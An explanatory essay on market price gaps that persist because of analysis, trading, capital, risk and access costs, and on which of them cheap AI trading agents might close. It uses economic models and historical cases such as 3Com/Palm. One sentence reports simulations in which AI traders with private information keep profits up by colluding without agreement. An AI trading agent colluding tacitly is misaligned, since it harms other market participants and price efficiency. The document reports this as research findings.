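# Market inefficiencies protected by costs, and which of them cheap AI agents will close

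## What it means for a market to be efficient up to its costs

Economists call a market efficient when its prices reflect the available information about the things traded in it. Real prices do this imperfectly. For example, a share may trade a little below what the company's published accounts imply, and two contracts that must pay out the same amount may sell for slightly different sums. A price gap is the difference between a price and what the available information or a logically related price implies it should be. Traders who find a price gap can try to profit by arbitrage, which means buying the asset that is too cheap and selling a related one that is too expensive. Their trades push the two prices together. Textbook arbitrage carries no risk, but arbitrage in practice nearly always carries some.

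Many price gaps survive because finding them and trading on them would cost more than they yield. If an analyst needs an afternoon to find a ten-dollar pricing error, the error remains, because the analyst's time is worth more than that. AI agents (software built on an AI model that searches, decides and transacts for a person or firm with little supervision) could do the same work for very little money, and some of these errors should then disappear. Which cost was protecting an error determines whether it disappears, and how its disappearance would affect market stability and the information that prices carry.

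### Definitions that allow for costs

Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, noted that prices can fully reflect all available information only if information and trading cost nothing. Because both do cost something, he judged this extreme version of the efficient market hypothesis "surely false". He kept it as a benchmark because it spared him from having to decide what a reasonable cost would be.

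The version he thought more sensible came from Michael Jensen, who had proposed it in 1978. Prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on any more of it would not exceed the cost of acting. Put as a test, a market is efficient with respect to some body of information if nobody can make an economic profit by trading on that information, where economic profit means what remains after all costs and after a fair reward for risk. (Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that some error has to remain, or nobody would earn anything by gathering information.)

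Efficiency in Jensen's sense is a matter of degree. Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets*, following Fama, describes markets as becoming more efficient as information and trading get cheaper. The textbook chapter *Financial Market Efficiency* gives a historical example. In the early nineteenth century, investors who exploited price differences between the United States and London faced lags of several weeks and costs of several per cent, so large differences lasted. Institutional investors now complete international trades in seconds, for a few hundredths of a per cent (basis points) or even a few thousandths. A 2 per cent gap that nobody could have exploited profitably in 1820 would be enormous relative to today's costs.

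Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger define efficiency relative to the forecasting models available at the time as well as the information, and *Chasing Trends down Wall Street* (Kahra, Schadewitz and Blevins, 2005) adopts their definition. Profits that traders could make only with an undiscovered model don't make a market inefficient. A new forecasting method can therefore earn money for a "honeymoon" period, until enough investors use it. By this definition, a market could be efficient relative to human analysts with spreadsheets and inefficient relative to AI agents at the same time.

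Kahra and colleagues tested their own trend-following rule on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The rule beat holding the index from the early 1960s until the late 1970s or early 1980s, then stopped working. They could not tell whether investors had learned the pattern or the market had changed.

### The five costs

Analysis cost is what a trader spends on data, labour and computing to find a price gap and work out the right price. The trader pays it before knowing whether a gap exists, and it is about the same for ten contracts as for ten thousand. Execution cost consists of fees, the bid-ask spread (the amount by which the price for buying immediately exceeds the price for selling immediately) and the adverse price movement that one's own order causes. Capital cost is the return forgone on money committed to a position, plus the cost of borrowing money or securities. It grows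 with the size of the position and the time until the gap closes.

Risk is a cost because a gap can widen before it closes. Kahra and colleagues describe a trader who stakes less than the size of the gap would justify, for fear of having to sell at a loss before the price corrects. Access, the fifth cost, covers rules about who may trade, caps on how much they may hold, and whether anyone can sell short, which means borrowing an asset and selling it to profit from a fall in its price. Economists use the phrase "limits to arbitrage" for the capital, risk, legal and short-selling constraints that stop traders from closing a gap they can see.

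Together the five costs set the cost band, the range within which trading on a price gap loses money after costs. A market is efficient up to its costs when every gap lies inside the band. The band differs between traders, and the one that limits price gaps is that of the trader with the lowest costs and enough money to move the price. *Market Efficiency*, a set of teaching notes from New York University's Stern School of Business, lists the conditions for a gap to close. The asset must trade, the costs must be smaller than the expected profit, and there must be investors who recognise the gap, can carry out the strategy and have the resources to keep trading until the gap is gone.

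Trading costs can account for much of what looks like mispricing. A 1986 study by Kenneth French and Richard Roll, reviewed by Fama, estimated how much of a stock's daily price variance came from temporary movements that later reverse, as movements caused by mispricing would. For the average stock on the New York Stock Exchange, the upper bound was 11.7 per cent. Some of that came from the recorded price bouncing between the buying and selling quotes, and correcting for this bounce reduced the estimate to 4.1 per cent. For the smallest fifth of companies, it fell from 26.9 to 4.7 per cent. Traders can't profit from the bounce because they have to pay the spread between the quotes. However, the method can miss errors that take years to fade, which Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers showed with simple models leave almost no trace in short-run returns.

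### The profit rule and a worked example

Suppose a contract is mispriced by *e*, the execution cost is *t* per contract, and *q* contracts are available at that price. Let *F* be the analysis cost, which does not depend on *q*, and *K* the capital cost of the whole position. Leaving risk and access aside for the moment, the trade is worth taking only if

*q*(*e* − *t*) > *F* + *K*.

Dividing by *q* gives the edge of the cost band, the smallest gap that pays: *e* must exceed *t* + *K*/*q* + *F*/*q*.

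Contracts on a prediction market pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose the event has in effect already happened, so a contract is worth $1.00, but it sells for 98 cents. If execution costs 1 cent per contract and 1,000 contracts are on offer, the gain before other costs is 1,000 × (2 − 1) cents, or $10.

If it takes $50 of an analyst's time to establish that the contract is worth a dollar, nobody trades and the price stays at 98 cents. If the analysis cost falls to $1, the result depends on when the market settles. The position costs $980, and at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, financing it costs about $0.94 a week. If the market settles in a week, the trader makes about $8. If it settles in six months, the capital cost is $24.50 and the trader loses $15.50.

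Here is the smallest gap that pays, in cents per contract, with the purchase price held at 98 cents:

| Analysis cost | Settlement in one week | Settlement in six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 6.09 | 8.45 |
| $5 | 1.59 | 3.95 |
| $1 | 1.19 | 3.55 |
| $0 | 1.09 | 3.45 |

Cheap analysis greatly narrows the band for the contract that settles in a week, because most of that band was analysis cost. For the six-month contract, the band is still almost three and a half cents even when analysis is free, so trading on the 2-cent error remains unprofitable. The trade breaks even at 67 days to settlement when analysis costs $1, and at only 74 days when it is free.

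The number of contracts matters as much as the time to settlement. With 10,000 on offer, the gain would be $100, and a human analyst costing $50 would already have made the trade if settlement were a week away. With 100 on offer, the gain is $1, and the analysis has to cost less than about 91 cents. So the gaps that cheap analysis makes worth trading should be mostly in small markets that were never worth a professional's time, and each would yield little money.

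The example overstates the trader's profit in two ways. First, *F* must also cover the searches that find nothing. If checking a contract costs $1 and one contract in fifty has a gap, each gap costs $50 to find, and the trader is back in the human analyst's position. Second, the example treats payment as certain. If the true chance of payment is 99 per cent, the contract is worth 99 cents, the gap equals the execution cost, and the gain is zero. At 99.5 per cent, the expected gain is $5 before the other costs, with a one-in-two-hundred chance of losing the whole $990 outlay. A cheap agent whose probability estimate is off by one percentage point can turn this trade from a profit into a loss.

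### Wrong prices that nobody can exploit

A price is correct if it matches the best estimate that the available information allows. A contract that sells at 60 cents and ends up worthless may have been priced correctly, since an event with a 60 per cent chance often fails to happen. The absence of easy profits also does not prove that prices are correct.

Houses are the standard example of a market where overpricing can last but underpricing tends not to. Suppose every well-informed investor thinks houses in some town are a fifth too expensive. To profit from the coming fall, they would have to sell houses they do not own, and nobody lends out houses for that purpose as brokers lend shares. The sceptics can refuse to buy, and those who already own a house there can sell it, but prices can stay high as long as there are enough optimists to buy the houses on offer. If houses were a fifth too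 cheap, anyone with the money could buy one. Cheap analysis would lead more people to agree with the sceptics without giving them a way to bet on that opinion, though it could still lower prices if it led some optimists not to buy.

Prediction markets offered a starker case during the 2016 US presidential campaign, when PredictIt, a market open to Americans, at one point put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60 per cent while the international exchange Betfair had it at 80. A trader who bought Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump at 20 cents on Betfair would have paid 80 cents and received a dollar, before fees, whichever of them won. But PredictIt took 10 per cent of profits and 5 per cent of withdrawals and allowed no more than $850 in a contract, and US rules kept Americans off most overseas markets. Both prices were public, so spotting the gap took almost no analysis,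 and an AI agent would have made no difference.

The PredictIt case is useful as evidence because nobody needs a theory of elections to see the error. Showing that an asset is mispriced usually requires a model of what it ought to return given its risk, and when the asset earns more than the model predicts, either the market or the model may be at fault. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem. He considered it more serious than any vagueness about costs and doubted that anyone would ever measure the degree of market efficiency precisely. Comparing logically related claims largely avoids the problem, because two contracts that pay out on exactly the same event should have the same price under any model.

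### What AI agents do in research and trading now

AI agents mainly affect the cost of analysis, and professional firms are using them there. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, October 2026) covers a New York conference where the hedge fund Bridgewater described a system that proposes research questions without being asked. Two Sigma, another fund, described automatic tracking of who owns each AI agent and which tools it can reach, which suggests the firm has too many agents to track by hand. Hedgeweek's *AI-powered hedge fund startups seek edge over industry giants* reports that start-up funds are going further, using fleets of AI tools to screen companies, analyse earnings and recommend investments with far fewer staff. Human managers still make the final decisions.

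People also remain in charge of placing orders. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, Lyudvig (2026) interviewed Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of the asset manager Acadian, about AI-driven execution alongside human oversight. The traders in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and relationships between people still matter in their business, though they have an obvious stake in that view.

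Some private investors are less cautious. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) described in September how Americans without a trading desk are writing trading algorithms with AI and handing their portfolios to agents. *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments ‘Without Lifting a Finger’* (Small, 2026) found agents managing real money that same month. The profit rule suggests that analysis costs would matter most for people like these, because someone with $2,000 to invest can't spread $50 of research over a million dollars as a fund can.

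It is harder to say how far the cost of analysis has fallen, because firms seldom publish what they spend on a piece of research. The nearest thing to a figure is a forecast by Divya Nettimi, founder of the $2 billion hedge fund Avala Global. In Bloomberg's *Fleet of AI Bots Will Supercharge Hedge Fund Power, Nettimi Says* (2026), she said that an analyst who used to cover 20 stocks might cover 200 by managing a fleet of agents, and that funds could have such fleets within three to five years. That would cut the analyst's pay per stock by 90%, not counting the cost of computing. The same cut would lower the cost of analyzing the 98-cent contract from $50 to $5. The trade would then make about $4 if the market settles in a week and lose $19.50 if it settles in six months.

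## Theory: how much error remains when analysis becomes cheap

The profit rule treats the size of a price gap as given. In a market with many traders, each one who does the analysis and trades on it moves the price towards the right value and leaves less profit for the next. The number of traders who pay for analysis and the size of the remaining error therefore depend on each other. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) derives the equilibrium between the two, and much later theory starts from its model.

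### What the price gives away

One unit of a risky asset pays *u* = θ + ε at the end of a period. Anyone can learn θ, which might be what a careful reading of a company's accounts shows about its profits, by paying an analysis cost *c*. Nobody can learn ε in advance. Informed traders have paid *c* and know θ, while uninformed traders see only the price *P*. The traders are otherwise alike, with the same risk aversion, *a*, and each is too small to move the price alone. The supply of the asset, *x* per trader, varies at random, which represents noise traders who sell when they need cash and buy when they have some. All the random quantities are normally distributed and independent of each other. For simplicity, money earns no interest.

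Grossman and Stiglitz give everyone an exponential utility function, which makes a trader's appetite for risk independent of wealth. Such a trader buys an amount equal to the expected profit per unit, divided by *a* times the variance of that profit. An informed trader therefore buys (θ − *P*)/(*a*·Var(ε)). An uninformed trader uses the same formula with the best estimate of *u* that the price allows, and with a larger variance. If a share λ of traders is informed, the price settles where

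λ(θ − *P*)/(*a*·Var(ε)) + (1 − λ)·(uninformed demand) = *x*.

Uninformed demand depends on the price and on nothing else that varies. Anyone who sees the price and understands the market can therefore move the known terms to one side and work out what is left:

*w* = θ − (*a*·Var(ε)/λ)·(*x* − average *x*).

The price reveals only *w*, so a high price may mean that θ is high or just that there are few sellers that day. The supply shock obscures θ less when more traders are informed, when they are less risk-averse, and when ε is small, because in each case informed traders as a group respond more strongly to what they know.

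Knowing θ reduces the variance a trader faces from Var(ε) + Var(θ|*P*) to Var(ε), where Var(θ|*P*) is the uncertainty about θ that remains for someone who has seen the price. In this model that reduction is worth (1/2*a*)·ln(1 + Var(θ|*P*)/Var(ε)) in money. As long as this exceeds *c*, more traders pay, the price reveals more, and the value of paying falls. Entry stops when the two are equal:

exp(2*ac*) = 1 + Var(θ|*P*)/Var(ε).

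The error left in the price is Var(ε)·(exp(2*ac*) − 1), which for small *c* is roughly proportional to the cost of analysis. It doesn't depend on the amount of noise trading. If noise traders become more active, the price becomes less informative, which makes information worth more, so more traders become informed until the price is exactly as informative as before.

### A worked example

Let *a* = 2, let θ and ε each have a variance of 1, and let Var(*x*) be 0.04. At *c* = 0.1, the formula gives a remaining variance of exp(0.4) − 1 = 0.49. The blur in *w* has a variance of (2/λ)² × 0.04 = 0.16/λ², which must be about 0.97 for the remaining variance to be 0.49. The informed share, λ, is therefore about 0.41. The same steps give the other rows.

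| Analysis cost *c* | Share of traders who pay | Variance of θ that remains after seeing the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 0.032 | 1.00 | 0.138 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.138 |

Nobody pays to learn θ if it costs more than 0.173, which is what θ is worth to the only person who knows it. Below that, each cut in the cost removes some error until *c* reaches about 0.032, when everyone is informed and further cuts change nothing. The price still differs from θ. If supply averages zero, the price equals θ − 2*x*, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.4.

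Every trader can see this gap. If the price is 0.4 below θ, each buys only 0.2 units, because ε has a standard deviation of 1 and could easily turn the expected gain into a loss. The gap compensates traders for that risk, and it would narrow if more traders shared the risk. Doubling the number of traders would halve each one's share of a supply shock, cut Var(*x*) to 0.01, and lower the remaining variance from 0.138 to 0.038. Grossman and Stiglitz hold the number of traders fixed, so the remaining variance in the example would fall if cheap AI agents also brought in new people with money to invest.

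AI might also improve analysis, so that θ includes things nobody could learn before. Suppose the same cost of 0.1 now buys more knowledge, raising Var(θ) to 1.5 and lowering Var(ε) to 0.5. The variance left after seeing the price drops from 0.49 to 0.25. The share of traders who pay for analysis falls from 0.41 to 0.37, because the price becomes a better guide and some traders can stop paying. Better analysis doesn't always reduce this share. Grossman and Stiglitz show that when information starts out poor, improving it leads more traders to pay for it. As analysis comes close to revealing everything about the payoff, the share approaches zero.

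### If noise traders improve or leave

Some of the private investors now handing their portfolios to AI agents were probably noise traders before, and agents may stop them making bad trades. Suppose noise trades halve in size, so that Var(*x*) falls to 0.01. At *c* = 0.1, the informed share halves to 0.20 and the price stays exactly as informative as before. At *c* = 0.02, where analysis was already cheap enough for everyone to pay for it, the remaining variance falls from 0.138 to 0.083 and about a third of traders stop paying.

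Without noise, the model has no competitive equilibrium. If anyone is informed, the price reveals θ completely, so those who paid 0.1 to learn it could have read it from the price for free. If nobody is informed, the price reveals nothing, and knowing θ is worth 0.173 to the first person who pays 0.1 for it. Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trade vanishes as noise approaches zero. Trade vanishes in their model when analysis becomes very cheap as well, because everyone then holds the same beliefs. In a market with very accurate prices, it may be hard to find anyone to trade with.

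New contracts can remove noise too. Grossman and Stiglitz add a second security that pays 1 if *u* is above average and 0 otherwise, like a prediction market contract. Under weak assumptions, the two prices together reveal θ, so traders no longer have an incentive to pay for it. They concluded that competitive markets can reach equilibrium only because costly transactions limit the number of markets. AI agents would weaken that limit if they made it cheap to run and trade thousands of related contracts.

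Breugem (2026) shows in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* that the breakdown comes from the model's exponential utility function. Suppose three equally rich traders have independent evidence on an event that started at even odds. If each puts the chance at 50 per cent, their combined evidence also implies 50 per cent. If they put it at 90, 30 and 30 per cent, the combined evidence implies about 62 per cent. With logarithmic utility, another common choice, and traders who don't yet learn from the price, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens trades at the average of their beliefs. That is 50 cents in both cases, so traders can't tell from the price alone which case they are in.

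When Breugem solved the model numerically with traders who do learn from the price, the price still did not reveal all the information. Private information kept a positive value, and people went on trading. Under exponential utility without noise, by contrast, the outcome is the one in Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem, where rational people have no reason to trade on private information because an offer to trade reveals it. So a market need not shut down when noise traders leave, though informed traders would still lose the income they earn from noise traders' losses.

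### Paying someone else to do the analysis

Most investors pay a fund manager to analyse investments for them, and they first have to find a manager who is informed. *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management* (Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2018) adds the market for fund managers to the Grossman–Stiglitz model. A manager pays a research cost *k* to become informed and can then trade for any number of clients. An investor pays a search cost to find a manager and check that the manager is informed, and the two then bargain over a fee.

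"Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management" measures the inefficiency of the price, η, as half the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the variance of the asset's value given only the price, and the denominator is its variance given the manager's information. An investor gains η/γ from informed investing before fees, where γ is risk aversion, and bargaining sets the manager's fee at half of that gain. In equilibrium, the cost of finding a manager uses up the other half. The market is "efficiently inefficient" when the error in prices is just large enough to pay for both the manager's research and the investor's search.

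Gârleanu and Pedersen used this to estimate the error from fees. If investors pay 1 per cent a year and have a relative risk aversion of 3, a conventional value, then η is 2 × 1% × 3, or 6 per cent. Uncertainty about the asset's value, measured as a standard deviation, is then about 6 per cent lower for someone who knows the manager's information than for someone who sees only the price. If an uninformed investor's Sharpe ratio (the average return above a riskless investment, divided by its standard deviation) is 0.40, an informed investor's would be about 0.53. Gârleanu and Pedersen point out that such a difference is hard to detect in data. The 6 per cent estimate depends on the assumption that fees measure what managers know. Pedersen also works for AQR, a firm that charges such fees.

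In their closed-form example, the error η is proportional to *k* raised to the power 0.44 times the search cost raised to the power 0.56. If *k* fell by the 90 per cent that Divya Nettimi forecast for analysts' pay per stock, η would fall by 64 per cent, from 6 per cent to a little over 2 per cent. Cutting search costs by 90 per cent instead would lower η by 72 per cent, and cutting both costs by 90 per cent would lower it by 90 per cent. The exponents depend on an assumed search-cost function, so the exact split between the two costs is unreliable, but if only research became cheaper, investors would still bear the cost of finding out whose research to trust.

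As the cost of finding a skilled manager approaches zero and the number of investors grows very large, prices become fully efficient even if research stays expensive, because a few huge managers spread its cost over all their clients. An investor who uses an AI agent instead of a manager no longer needs those economies of scale, but still has to find out whether the agent's analysis is any good. Gârleanu and Pedersen also find that investors can't fully judge a manager's quality from free signals such as fund size. If they could, nobody would pay to check managers, and those signals would no longer indicate quality.

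The model leaves out conflicts between managers and clients, including the one Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described, in which clients withdraw their money while a price gap is still widening.

### Errors that more computing cannot find

In both models, a trader who pays to learn θ learns it. For many errors in share prices, traders can't buy equivalent information at any price. A share's alpha is the average return it earns beyond what its exposure to common risks explains, and a share with a positive alpha is underpriced. The direct way to estimate an alpha is usually to look at past returns, which are mostly noise. In *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024) calculated how much profit even the best statistical method could earn from such noisy data.

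If a share's alpha gives it a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, it takes about 20 years of data for the estimated alpha to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, a *t*-statistic of 1.96. For a share whose own price movements have a standard deviation of 30 per cent a year, a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 means an alpha of 13 per cent a year, which would be a glaring mispricing. An alpha of 3 per cent a year on the same share would take almost 400 years of data to reach that threshold.

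Searching through many shares makes it harder to tell real alphas from luck. If 10 shares out of 1,000 are mispriced, about 50 of the other 990 will pass a test at the 5 per cent significance level by chance. Da and colleagues show that traders can earn what they would earn with perfect knowledge only if the typical *t*-statistic of a mispriced share is well above √(−2 ln ρ), where ρ is the proportion of shares that are mispriced. This threshold is about 3 when ρ is 1 per cent.

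A trader doesn't have to be sure about any single share, because a portfolio can combine many weak signals. Da and colleagues construct the best such portfolio, which shrinks each estimate according to how likely it is to be luck. Suppose there are 1,000 shares, 20 years of data and alphas of the size just described. If one share in a hundred is mispriced, this portfolio has about 6 per cent of the Sharpe ratio that perfect knowledge would give, and if one in ten is mispriced, it has 17 per cent.

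They then studied monthly returns on American shares from 1965 to 2020. The best portfolios a trader could have built had Sharpe ratios below 0.7. A trader who knew the alphas exactly would have averaged more than 4.8. A researcher looking back could therefore conclude that the market was full of errors, even though no trader at the time could have made much from them. Uncertainty about the right price widens the cost band even when analysis and trading are free, as they are in this model.

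The limit applies to any method that learns alphas from past returns, including machine learning, and faster computers don't produce more years of data. An AI agent can get round it only by using information that isn't in the returns. Traders already have some such information, in company accounts for example, so Da and colleagues also tested 1,273 portfolios built by sorting shares on published characteristics, and again found Sharpe ratios below 0.7. Their analysis does not cover rapid trading. They cite a deep-learning strategy by Guijarro-Ordonez and colleagues that did well on price reversals lasting days or weeks, and they suggest that part of its return was a reward for supplying liquidity, which means standing ready to trade when others want to.

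The statistical limit matters much less for claims whose payoffs are logically related. Da and colleagues expect the uncertainty to be small in the pricing of derivatives, where one asset's payoff depends on another's by contract. An agent that reads two contracts and finds that they must pay the same amount doesn't need a history of returns. Cheap analysis should therefore do more to close price gaps between related claims than to correct the average prices of ordinary shares.

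### AI traders that learn only from prices

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) models what AI traders can earn if they have computing power but no information of their own. People and AI programs repeatedly trade one asset alongside noise traders. In every round, each person gets a private, imperfect signal of the asset's value. Some people, called "cursed" in the model, use their own signal correctly but ignore what the price reveals about other people's signals. Others take this into account, with varying sophistication.

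The AI traders see no signals. Each tries out rules of the form "buy this much at this price", tracks how profitable each has been, and uses the more profitable ones more often. Dou and colleagues prove that all the AI traders end up with the same rule, although they start from different ones. A perfectly rational trader who knew only the price would use this rule, so the AI traders become the uninformed traders of Grossman and Stiglitz. The proof requires that the AI traders keep trying other rules and that their collective behavior only weakly affects each rule's profitability.

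The AI traders all follow the same rule. Each buys (*E*[*v*|*p*] − *p*)/γ, where *E*[*v*|*p*] is the best estimate of the asset's value that the price allows and γ is now a trading cost. Other traders will sell them only a limited amount, so as the number of AI traders grows, the difference between estimate and price has to shrink, and each AI trader's profit falls to zero. Any error that can be detected from the price alone disappears. The error that people can detect only with their private signals remains, and they can still profit from it. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) likewise finds that extra computing is worth less to a trader once rivals' AI has put the same analysis into the price.

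AI traders can still earn more than people, but only under narrow conditions. The most sophisticated people always earn more than AI traders because they have their own signals and can also read the price. Whether AI traders earn more than cursed traders depends on the amount of noise trading and the quality of private signals. Cursed traders earn more if the standard deviation of noise trading is above ψσ/2γ, where ψ is the mass of human traders (how many the model has) and σ is the standard deviation of the asset's value. If it is below the same expression with ψ counting only cursed traders, AI traders earn more when private signals are of middling quality. Very precise signals give cursed traders an advantage that AI traders can't make up by reading the price, and when signals are very poor, the price contains too little for AI traders to learn.

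In the example Dou and colleagues plot, cursed and sophisticated people each have a mass of 0.3, and σ and γ are both 1. Cursed traders therefore always win when noise is above 0.30, and the AI traders can win when it is below 0.15. The two theorems don't determine what happens in between.

Skilled people always win in this model largely because it gives people signals and AI traders none. Dou and colleagues did this to isolate what learning from prices can achieve. An AI agent that reads company filings or the rules of a contract would be closer to an informed trader with a very low *c*, and their theorems don't rule out such an agent beating people. The model also assumes that each AI trader is too small to influence prices. Dou, Goldstein and Ji drop that assumption in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, and find in simulations that AI traders with private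 information can keep their profits up by colluding without any agreement.

The crowding result depends less on the lack of signals. If many agents buy the same public analysis and trade on it in the same way, their combined demand should still remove most of the profit from it. That demand would not remove the gap that pays traders for carrying risk, because an agent trading for a person with limited savings has to stop buying once its owner can't afford a larger loss.

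## Visible price gaps that stayed open

In the models so far, traders who know the right price can trade on it, limited only by their appetite for risk. Some real price gaps have lasted for months or even decades after newspapers and academics pointed them out. Analyzing these gaps cost almost nothing, so they show which other costs can keep a gap open.

### When clients withdraw their money

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the fact that professional arbitrageurs mostly trade with other people's money. Their clients can't evaluate the trades, so they judge arbitrageurs by past returns. If a price gap widens, the arbitrageur loses money and clients withdraw funds, even though the trade's expected return has risen. Noise-trader risk is the danger that noise traders will push a wrong price further from fair value before it corrects.

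In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, there is one unit of an asset that will certainly be worth $1 in the third period. Noise traders are too pessimistic, so without arbitrageurs the price in the first period would be 70 cents. Arbitrageurs know the true value and manage 20 cents, and each cent they invest raises the price by a cent. If they invest everything, the price is 90 cents.

In the second period the noise traders may become gloomier, so that the price without arbitrageurs would be 60 cents. The arbitrageurs' holdings then lose value, and clients react. Suppose funds shrink by *a* per cent for each 1 per cent the position loses. The arbitrageurs' remaining money, *F*, and the price, *p*, depend on each other:

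*F* = 0.20 × [1 − *a*(0.90 − *p*)/0.90] and *p* = 0.60 + *F*.

Shleifer and Vishny use *a* = 1.2. The same equations give the other rows.

| Clients' response to the loss | Money left | Price | Share of the asset that arbitrageurs hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They replace it in full | 20.0 cents | 80.0 cents | 25.0% |
| They neither add nor withdraw (*a* = 1) | 17.1 cents | 77.1 cents | 22.2% |
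| They withdraw a little (*a* = 1.2) | 16.4 cents | 76.4 cents | 21.4% |
| They withdraw more (*a* = 2) | 12.0 cents | 72.0 cents | 16.7% |
| They withdraw a lot (*a* = 3) | 0 | 60.0 cents | 0% |

Arbitrageurs held 22.2 per cent of the asset in the first period, so whenever *a* is above 1 they sell as the price falls. At 76.4 cents the asset offers a certain profit of 31 per cent, up from 11 per cent when they bought it. The table assumes they invested everything at the start. With *a* = 1.2, that is their best choice if they think the chance of a second shock is below 35 per cent. If they think it is higher, they hold some cash back, and the first-period price is further from $1.

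The clients in this model are rational, but they can't tell whether a loss came from bad luck or a bad manager. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that new money would replace the money clients withdraw, because arbitrageurs specialise and outsiders seldom have the experience or reputation to raise money for an unfamiliar market.

### 3Com and Palm

On 2 March 2000, 3Com, a profitable maker of computer network equipment, sold about 5 per cent of Palm, its hand-held computer subsidiary, to the public. 3Com planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they held. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least 1.525 Palm shares.

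*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) reports that Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so 3Com should have been worth at least $145 a share. 3Com closed at $81.81. These prices implied that everything else 3Com owned was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total, although 3Com had more than $10 a share in cash and securities. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* covered the discrepancy the next day.

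The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short. A trader who put equal amounts into each side at the first day's close would have made 28 per cent, before the fee for borrowing Palm shares, by the day after 3Com announced the distribution date, about ten weeks later. According to a broker's records obtained for *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (Cherkes, Jones and Spatt, 2024), the fee was about 25 per cent a year from 10 April to 9 May and about 50 per cent after that. At 25 per cent, ten weeks of borrowing would have cost only about 5 per cent, so the fee alone can't explain why the gap stayed open.

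The larger problem was finding shares to borrow. Few Palm shares were trading, and the brokers and institutions that controlled much of the stock had generally agreed not to lend it straight after the sale. 3Com could not legally lend its 95 per cent, because it had not registered those shares for public trading. Anyone who did borrow shares risked the lender demanding them back after a price rise.

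Lamont and Thaler estimated the full cost of shorting from the prices of options, which a trader can combine into a position that pays the same as a share. On 17 March, selling Palm short this way brought in 14 per cent less than the share price for a position lasting until May, and 29 per cent less for one lasting until November. Traders accepted those prices, presumably because they couldn't short the real shares on better terms.

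The gap closed gradually as more shares became available to borrow. Short sales rose from 19 per cent of the publicly traded Palm shares in the first month to 45 per cent in the second and 148 per cent in July. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. The implied value of the rest of 3Com turned positive in early May, right after 3Com announced that the distribution would go ahead.

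AI agents might have sped this up a little. Lamont and Thaler describe a share-lending market in which borrowers and lenders have to find each other and strike individual deals, and which works poorly for shares in private investors' accounts. Agents managing those accounts could have offered the shares for loan, but they could not have released the 95 per cent of Palm that 3Com held.

Cheap analysis might have had more effect on the people buying Palm. On 17 March they could have used options to buy the equivalent of a Palm share, for delivery in November, for 23 per cent less. Lamont and Thaler suspect many of these buyers knew nothing about options, and an AI assistant could have explained them. But the press had already explained that 3Com was a cheaper way to own Palm, and people kept buying Palm.

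Cherkes and colleagues think the prices were rational. Publicly traded Palm shares were worth more than the ones inside 3Com because they earned lending fees, and because the distribution might have fallen through. They accept that somebody had to hold Palm shares without lending them, and suggest that these holders doubted the distribution would happen. This doesn't explain why the holders preferred the shares to the options, whose payoff didn't depend on the distribution. Lamont and Thaler's account fits those holders better, while Cherkes and colleagues explain why the two prices moved together so loosely before May.

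### Royal Dutch and Shell

From 1907 Royal Dutch, based in the Netherlands, and Shell, based in Britain, ran a single oil group and split its income 60 to 40. Royal Dutch's total market value should therefore have been 1.5 times Shell's. Between 1980 and 1995 Royal Dutch ranged from about 35 per cent too cheap by this measure to about 15 per cent too expensive.

Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, studied this and similar pairs, in which each share's price tends to move with the market where it trades most. They tested six explanations, including voting rights, currency movements, dividend timing and differences in investors' taxes. Only taxes explained any of the pattern, and only part of it. They suggested that the rest might come from the moods of local investors or from some other barrier between the markets, such as conflicts between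 fund managers and clients.

Both companies were large, and their shares were easy to trade. Leonard Rosenthal and Colin Young found that, in the 1980s, trading costs would still have used up the profits of rules designed to exploit the gap. The greater difficulty was that nothing forced the two prices to meet by a set date, whereas the planned distribution did so for 3Com and Palm. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management bet on the gap narrowing in 1997, when Royal Dutch was 8 to 10 per cent too expensive relative to Shell. A year later, heavy losses elsewhere forced the fund to close the position when the gap was about 22 per cent. The gap ended when the two companies merged in 2005.

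Noise-trader risk was therefore the main obstacle to arbitrage, and an agent that could calculate the gap instantly would have faced the same risk. But agents could narrow such a gap by choosing shares for ordinary investors. A London investor who wanted a stake in the group could have bought whichever share was cheaper, without selling short or needing the gap to close by a set date. If local investors' moods caused the gap, such substitution could shrink it without arbitrage.

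### Covered interest parity

Covered interest parity is the rule that a dollar should earn the same whether its owner deposits it directly or converts it into another currency, deposits that, and locks in the exchange rate for converting it back. Suppose a three-month dollar deposit pays 4 per cent a year, a Swiss franc deposit pays 0.5 per cent, and locking in the exchange rate adds 3.7 per cent. The route through francs then pays 4.2 per cent, 20 basis points more than the dollar deposit. A bank that borrows $1 billion at 4 per cent and lends it through francs makes $500,000 in three months before costs, with no currency risk.

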